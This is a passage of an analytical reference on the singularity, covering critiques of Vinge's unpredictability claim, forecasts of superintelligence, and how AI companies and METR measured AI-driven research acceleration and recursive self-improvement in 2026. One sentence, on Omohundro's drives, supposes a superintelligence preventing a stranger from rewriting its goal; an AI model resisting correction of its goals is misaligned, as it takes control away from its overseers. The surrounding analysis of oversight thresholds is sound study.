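3. So "the singularity", defined by what people can't know, is a relation between some observers and some events. Someone who says that it is coming, as one might say of a comet, has treated the relation as one more event.
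4. Every possible future fits the definition, whether people flourish, die out or hardly notice a difference. The claim that a singularity is coming therefore gives nobody any idea what to expect.

In *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) responded to someone who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He argued that such a singularity would be "observer-moment relative". If he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would happen for him, even if computing power exploded all around him. He suggested calling this limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

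A year later, Michael Lorrey argued in a mailing-list discussion that people who become more intelligent as they approach the singularity will also see further ahead, so they will never reach it. He thought the internet was already incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998, who would therefore see its users as beyond the singularity. On this definition, whether the singularity has happened, or ever can, depends on the observer.

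Someone can accept the objection and still expect superintelligence. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between Dvorsky and Naam, Dvorsky was the one who believed in machine superintelligence, yet he wanted to retire the word "singularity" because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know".

The second step seems clearly right, but the third is weaker than it looks. Things that depend on the observer can still happen, and people can forecast them. A solar eclipse is total only for people in a narrow strip of ground, yet astronomers can predict its start there to within seconds. It would be just as legitimate to forecast that certain people will lose the ability to predict certain things by a certain date. Most claims about an unknowable future don't specify who these people are or what they are trying to predict.

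The fourth step is also too strong, because the definition does exclude one outcome, in which people's forecasts keep working as well as before. The definition therefore contains a claim about forecasting, but none about the world being forecast.

### Thirteen comments on Vinge

Hanson (1998) organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to examine the idea more carefully than people had in conversation. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each of them, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list that September. Vinge remarked that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. These commentators more often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

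The writer Damien Broderick came closest to making this objection. He reported that the transhumanist Anders Sandberg had distinguished three versions of the singularity. In the "Transcension", people change into something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is when progress starts to slow, and the "Prediction Horizon" is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Broderick wrote that the horizon resembles the Transcension only as "a side-effect of our ignorance". The horizon doesn't imply that anyone will create new universes or rewrite the laws of physics.

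Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version of the singularity because it stops people thinking. Once someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, the discussion ends, just as it does when believers say "It is the Will of God".

Bostrom and Hanson both called the idea of unpredictability a "mental block". Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about what follows a singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the question, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

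Hanson thought our vision of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. In a fog, a forecaster answering yes-or-no questions might get 90% right at one year ahead, 70% at ten years and 55% at fifty. With a wall, the forecaster would get 90% right up to some date and then drop to 50%, the result of guessing. For the wall to be the same for everyone, all forecasters would have to drop to 50% at the same date on every subject.

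The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko explained why that is unlikely. He pointed out that every prediction is an observer's estimate of particular quantities for a certain time ahead. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries from now but not next year's oil price. Chislenko thought that nobody had a good model of how technology and society develop together, so for most people the singularity had already arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving away.

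The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" could mean. A prediction only has to give some futures a higher probability than others, as people could before the American presidential election of 1996. In this sense, he thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

Nielsen's best examples were things that no intelligence will be able to do. Special relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982, two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future technology without new physics. Nielsen also gave an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which provably has no efficient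 solution on an ordinary or a quantum computer. A superintelligence could solve small cases, but cases of even modest size would take more time and space than it could ever have.

These predictions, including the one about copying quantum states, are sound, but they leave out most of what people want to know about the future. Nielsen admitted that he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even without AI.

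### Vinge's answer

Vinge conceded more than his essay suggests. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called the second claim, in this comparative form, very credible.

His intuition still favoured the strong version, that people could not know superhuman minds at all. But he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, who thought that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in general terms. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because, unlike people, they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between computers with different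 amounts of memory, not the gap between a computer and a wristwatch.

Vinge even described a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but the mind would draw on far more unconscious processing and so would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

He also explained that he used "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description, not to mean that anything becomes infinite. This is a modest claim, since it doesn't imply that no description is possible. But in slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) went further and wrote that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically" less knowable than what came before, which sounds like a property of the events themselves.

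In the mailing-list discussion, Vinge agreed with Bostrom and Lorrey that someone who became more than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two main reasons. First, people had passed earlier technological horizons by being flexible, but this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person travels towards it and past it. Vinge compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, where it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things.

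Both reasons concern the size and kind of the change, not our ignorance of it, so Vinge had moved from a claim about what people can know to one about what will happen. This answers the charge of reification well, but it makes unpredictability a likely effect of the singularity and no longer its definition.

In a post in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". But nine days later, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because the mild claim could be false. Superhuman minds might explain their work so well that people would understand new discoveries better than they understand today's. Researchers could test this by asking specialists, decade after decade, how well they follow the newest results in their field.

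Vinge also proposed signs that a singularity was approaching. He would bet on one if the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, and against one if programmers kept specifying every step of large systems. He thought it might be clear in ten or fifteen years which was happening. Another sign would be persistent unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs just moving to new industries. The first sign fits what has happened since, as companies now train the leading AI systems as neural networks and often can't predict how they will behave. However, these are signs that superhuman intelligence is coming, not that people will be unable to understand it.

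His own list of scenarios shows how the vaguer idea can be impossible to test. The first entry, that the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)", combines two outcomes that a test would have to tell apart.

### Foreseeing a cleverer mind

The main argument for the strong version starts from the assumption that you could always predict what a superintelligence would decide. You could then make the same decisions yourself, so you would be as intelligent as it is. But by definition it is more intelligent than any person, so you can't always predict it. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* gives the argument in nearly this form, and Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents it as a proof.

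The proof needs the extra condition that people must work out a superintelligence's decisions for themselves. If an honest superintelligence published its plans in advance, anyone who read them could predict its decisions without being especially clever. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A weak chess player can still predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an outcome changes the predictor's beliefs, so the measure depends on the observer, as the critics wanted. An observer who had given a move a 1% chance receives 6.6 bits of surprise when it happens, while one who had given it a 50% chance receives one bit.

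Predicting what a mind will do is also different from predicting what it will achieve. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary player, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, but it leads him to expect that Kasparov will win, and he would be wrong if Mr. G kept winning.

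Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, generalises the point. People become less confident about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't have predicted its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win.

This works because everybody knows what a chess player wants. Even if people don't know what a superintelligence wants, they can still reason about what would help with almost any goal. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine. Someone who recognised its superconducting cables could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

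Omohundro's drives are predictions of this kind. They exclude some behaviour without specifying any single move. Suppose a superintelligence had a long-term goal that more energy would serve. If it left free energy unused, or let a stranger rewrite its goal when it could easily have prevented this, that would count against Omohundro's account. His predictions are only as good as his assumptions about goals, but doubts about those assumptions don't show that prediction is impossible.

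Bostrom had reasoned in a similar way in 1998. He expected a superintelligence to keep its most fundamental values and to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. It would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. So one could list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built, and expect the future to settle into whatever arrangement best served one of those values. He conceded that the details might still be unpredictable. Someone might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe, but have no idea what such a universe would look like.

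The comparison with chess also makes the problem look easier than it is. The result of a chess game counts the same however the winner achieved it. But if people correctly predict that a superintelligence will end a disease, they will still care very much how it does so. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most have bad side effects. Daily life after a singularity would depend largely on such side effects, so the chess example doesn't refute Vinge's pessimism about predicting it.

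Hal Finney was more hopeful. He thought that people might be able to predict the simple aspects of superhuman behaviour that mattered to them. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, and this works well enough when a person tries to catch it. Such predictions can also fail, since avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from pesticide.

*Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 mailing-list post, distinguishes ordinary uncertainty from the kind that worried Vinge. People in 1798 couldn't predict what 1898 would be like, which is ordinary uncertainty. Vinge worried that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Someone who can think of ten outcomes and has no idea which will happen can give each a 10% chance. If an eleventh happens, they will have given it no chance at all, and ranking the ten more carefully wouldn't have helped. They can reserve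 some probability for outcomes they haven't thought of, but this won't tell them how to prepare.

Roden (2013) defends another part of Vinge's claim in *The Disconnection Thesis*. He argues that people could find out what posthumans would be like only by watching them come into being, because the answer depends on how that happens. His examples include minds that share a rich form of thought without language and no longer have beliefs or desires that anyone could put into sentences. Omohundro's reasoning might not apply to such minds, because it starts from what a system wants and expects.

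The ignorance that Roden describes is still a relation between people now and minds that don't yet exist. But if he is right, thinking harder won't remove it, which gives some meaning to Vinge's word "intrinsically". This ignorance covers what such minds would be like but not everything they might do, since even a mind without beliefs couldn't send a message faster than light.

### Claims about speed

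The objection doesn't apply to the other two main senses of "singularity". Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion are claims about how fast something grows, and they could be true even if people foresaw every step. Yudkowsky defined his Transcend Point by how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next, and in the same essay he said he wasn't advocating "unknowability".

Hanson showed in the 1998 discussion that one can test such claims. He took up an illustration of Yudkowsky's, similar to Solomonoff's example, in which computers as intelligent as people do the research and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. Hanson read this as a model in which the doubling time depends on how much thinking goes on in the world. On that reading, the doubling time should have fallen to a third of what it was in 1930, because the human population had tripled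 since then, but it had not. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback. They were arguing about population figures and computer speeds, and neither had to appeal to the unknowable.

Chislenko also made a criticism that does apply to claims about speed. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They watched population first, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed, and each time all of history seemed to lead up to that one explosion. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge answered that computing power deserves special attention because it is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. That is a reason to track computing power, but it doesn't show that its growth will continue.

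People can also reify the singularity by misreading the mathematics. When a growth equation gives an infinite value at some date, the equation has failed there, and anyone who expects the singularity on that date has mistaken a fault in the model for an event. For example, a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

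### Forecasts with dates

The best-known forecasts of a singularity are about machines and intelligence, not about what people will be able to foresee, so they can turn out to be false like any other forecast.

| Forecast | What would count as failure | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | no such machine by the end of 2000 | failed |
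| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | none by the end of March 2023 | failed |
| Vinge, 1993: he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | it came before 2005, or has not come by the end of 2030 | open, with four years left |
| Kurzweil: people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 | a smaller increase by the end of 2045 | open, with 19 years left |

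Good's forecast clearly failed, but it is hard to say how badly, because "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%, and 95% would have been a much larger error.

Vinge's two deadlines come from the same passage. He first wrote "the next 30 years", then noted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and added fixed dates to avoid the same ambiguity. The fixed dates were to his credit. In 2003 he said that the range from 2005 to 2030 still seemed reasonable, whereas repeating "the next 30 years" would have moved the deadline to 2033. *The Coming Technological Singularity* gives a third version in its abstract, that within thirty years people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. It is almost impossible to tell whether this version has come true, since people could have the means without knowing it or using them.

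AI systems already work much faster than people and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so someone could argue that Vinge's forecast has come true. But he also expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and people still decide which AI systems to build and when to turn them off. The fairest test is probably whether, at the end of 2030, the best people still do many important kinds of intellectual work better than any machine. If they do, his forecast will have failed. It would help to agree before then on which kinds of work count, because by 2031 each side will be tempted to choose the examples that suit it.

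Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 1998. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", but he explained that 2005 was a target date and not a prediction. He predicted the same range as Vinge.

Kurzweil forecasts a billionfold increase in "effective intelligence" by 2045, but there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The increase is at least measurable if the term means the computing power that a person can use, but if it means the ability to reason, nobody has said what a billion times as much would be. Anyone who expects smooth exponential growth can check the forecast before 2045. A billionfold increase takes roughly 30 doublings, so if they started now, each could take only seven or eight months. People's effective intelligence should then have grown about 33,000-fold by the middle of 2036.

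## How recursive self-improvement is measured in practice

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to developing AI, but they disagree about what the figures measure. Some count this contribution as recursive self-improvement, which by that definition began years ago. Others consider it only a step towards recursive self-improvement, which in their view has not yet begun.

### What the companies mean

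Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system being capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Read literally, the definition doesn't require the successor to be better at developing AI, which is what makes improvement recursive, though Anthropic presumably assumes it would be.

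OpenAI uses the term more loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that "rapid RSI" was not necessarily something to pursue. If recursive self-improvement can be full or rapid, it can presumably also be partial or slow. OpenAI's milestones describe the work an AI can do. It announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

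Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it" at xAI, although people were still involved. He expected full automation by the end of 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants AI "within limits" and without a high degree of autonomy, which seems to rule out recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense but not in every sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

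Thickstun's usage is close to the "prosaic" version that Jack Clark described, while Anthropic's definition matches Clark's "maximalist" one.

### The share of code that AI writes

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Engineers direct Claude and review its code instead of typing it themselves.

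How much AI speeds up a project depends on both the share of the work it affects and how much faster it makes that share. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours of work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the remaining 20 hours would limit the speedup to five times.

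The 80% in this example is a share of working time, but Anthropic's figure is a share of code. If writing code takes only half of the 100 hours, and AI does 80% of it ten times faster, 40 hours shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times faster. AI could even write 80% of the code without any speedup, if engineers kept writing their usual 100 lines a day and let an AI add 400 unnecessary lines.

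The figure measures one link in the feedback loop, the model's contribution to the code. It does not measure whether the code makes the next model better, or whether that model then contributes more.

### Code per engineer

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per person as they had in earlier years. It cautioned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code, but an AI might still use more lines than a person would.

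METR's Thomas Kwa thought the figure was still informative. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

The gain in research from extra code depends on how far that code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose a researcher used to split their time equally between code and other work, such as thinking and meetings. In one common model, where each kind of work can partly replace the other, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then yields about 2.8 times as much research.

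If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double this researcher's output and the amount of code they could use. Eight times as much code would therefore mean each piece of research now takes at least four times as much as before. This could easily happen. In the discussion of Kwa's argument, a reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

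### What staff report

Anthropic's staff have also estimated how much more productive AI makes them. The best-known estimate is the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used as a rough check on whether AI progress was self-sustaining. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this gain precisely, as meaning that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping this much.

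According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October 2026 Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The answers came partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as gains for the company. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

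People may also report how much faster AI makes a task instead of how much more value they produce. Someone who makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has worked 12 times as fast, but they have gained much less if they would never have spent an hour on that chart. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI tools.

Experiments can measure the speedup from AI without relying on self-reports, but participants can bias the results by choosing which tasks to include. METR (2026) found that developers left tasks out of a study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. If they leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the speedup.

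Staff estimates of how much Claude helps come closer than code counts to measuring research, but neither measures the effect on the next model. A researcher can say how much Claude helped this week without knowing whether the work will make Claude's successor a better research assistant.

### Speedups on training code

As a test, Anthropic has each new model try to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

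The improvement is very large, but most of the time saved came from the first tripling of the code's speed. If the original code took 52 hours to run, Opus 4's version would take about 17 hours and Mythos Preview's would take one. Opus 4 would save nearly 35 hours, and Mythos Preview would save 16 more.

This measure comes closer to measuring the feedback loop than the others do because faster training code helps people develop the next model. But engineers have presumably already optimised the code that trains Anthropic's leading models, so it may have much less room for improvement than the test code. The test also doesn't show whether the faster code led to a better model. The results, like the company's other figures, are unaudited.

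### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. If these tasks made up 26% of the working time and Claude did them instantly, research and development would be only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed.

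The share also depends on how people divide research into tasks and which tasks they give to Claude. It doesn't show whether the work Claude leads matters much to the next model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, but companies would normally automate the easiest parts first.

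### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR conducted at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to their models.

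METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, algorithms, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. It also read internal Anthropic documents and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and two of its experts on measuring acceleration helped collect and analyse the data. METR therefore depended on the company for its evidence, although it reached its own conclusions.

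The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

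Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real, but concedes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

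METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the added help from AI would have been 1.2, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The full effect of AI would be larger, because the earlier period already included some help from it.

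Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. This is consistent with Claude's 26%, which could have only a modest effect by itself. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

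### Evidence that the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and some of them did. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

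Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

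*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) complained that the public had received the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz suspected that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. The redacted evidence may well be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't know which they would have found convincing.

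McCandlish's defence is reasonable for details of training methods, but less convincing for results that Anthropic could publish without revealing how it achieved them, such as a range for the speedup in each area of research.

### What would show recursion

METR's assessment provides good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic develop AI faster, but a single comparison of before and after can't show whether the gains are recursive. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and rises by 20 now. If AI has provided a one-off boost, the index should rise by about 20 again next year. If better models keep making research faster, it could rise by 25 or 30 without any faster growth in staff or chips, but it could also stay at 20 because improvements are getting harder at the same rate.

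METR has started to test one part of the loop directly. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The design avoids the problem with volunteers because everyone had AI and no one could choose a task that suited their model. It can measure how much a newer model adds to one piece of research, but not whether that model would help people choose better research questions.

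The other part of the loop is the effect of the research on the next model. Anthropic could train two small models, one with the improvements Claude contributed and one without, and give both to researchers in an experiment like METR's. If the researchers with the first model got more done, Claude's work would have produced a better research assistant. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the effect was growing or shrinking. Small models might not be capable enough to help with research, though, and the same experiment with large ones would be very expensive.

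### Drawing a line for policy

A safety policy or law needs a threshold clear enough that someone can tell when a company has crossed it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should take more precautions, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

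In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment and said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

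One difficulty is choosing a baseline. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August claim compared the speed of the work with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the present pace of progress with the past. Under the rough calculation above, progress could be twice as fast as before while the added help from AI accounted for a factor of only 1.7. A company near the threshold could choose whichever comparison kept it below. Tests of individual tasks may not resolve this either, because Anthropic reported that its most concrete ones no longer captured improvements.

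In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks which configurations of AI development need stronger safeguards and how to tell them from routine work. This could be more useful than a single threshold for how much AI speeds up research. An AI that suggests code for people to test and one that trains and deploys its own successor might speed up research equally, but the second would need much closer supervision.

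Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has also proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement. The effect of such a ban would depend largely on how it defined the term. If it covered every AI contribution to a better AI, it would outlaw practices that Thickstun says are years old. If it covered only fully autonomous design of a successor, a company might comply by having one employee approve each design, even if that employee did not understand it.

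The four questions from the start of this reference show how differently these lines work:

| Possible line | What is the "self"? | What is the measure? | Must gains lead to further gains? | What would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs its successor autonomously (Anthropic's definition) | a line of AI systems | none specified | not explicitly | AI develops a successor without people |
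| AI doubles the speed of research | the company | speed with and without AI | no | a reliable estimate of at least 2 |
| AI can do a researcher's job (OpenAI's goal) | the AI system | the research tasks it can do | no | it does those tasks without close direction |
| AI contributes to a better AI (a broad ban) | the company or industry | any improvement in the new AI | no | AI did some of the work |

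These lines can be useful for policy even though none of them explicitly requires recursion. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, dangerous capabilities could still arrive before safety measures were ready. METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation, and a law that applied only to autonomous successors would have the same gap. It would be clearer to call such rules limits on acceleration or autonomy, and to keep "recursive self-improvement" for cases where there is evidence that each improvement helps produce the next.

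### Has the term become marketing?

Investors are likely to be more interested in a product that builds its own successor than in one that helps engineers write code. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published its unaudited figures days after filing to go public, and METR's assessment appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares. The incentive and the timing support the charge that "recursive self-improvement" has become a marketing term, especially when companies apply it to ordinary coding assistance.

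The charge doesn't fit everything Anthropic has published. In an essay, the company said that recursive self-improvement had not yet happened and warned readers not to take the eightfold increase in code as a gain in productivity. METR also found that the public risk report in August understated the acceleration, whereas a company trying to advertise it would have reason to overstate it. But Anthropic's incentives may differ between documents, since a large number can impress investors in an essay but create pressure to slow down in a risk report.

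Both kinds of document can be accurate and still leave very different impressions. Readers of only the essay would remember that engineers were producing eight times as much code, while readers of only the risk report would remember that research was less than twice as fast. Anthropic's figures would be much harder to dismiss as marketing if it gave investors and safety reviewers the same estimate of the overall speedup, with the same range of uncertainty.
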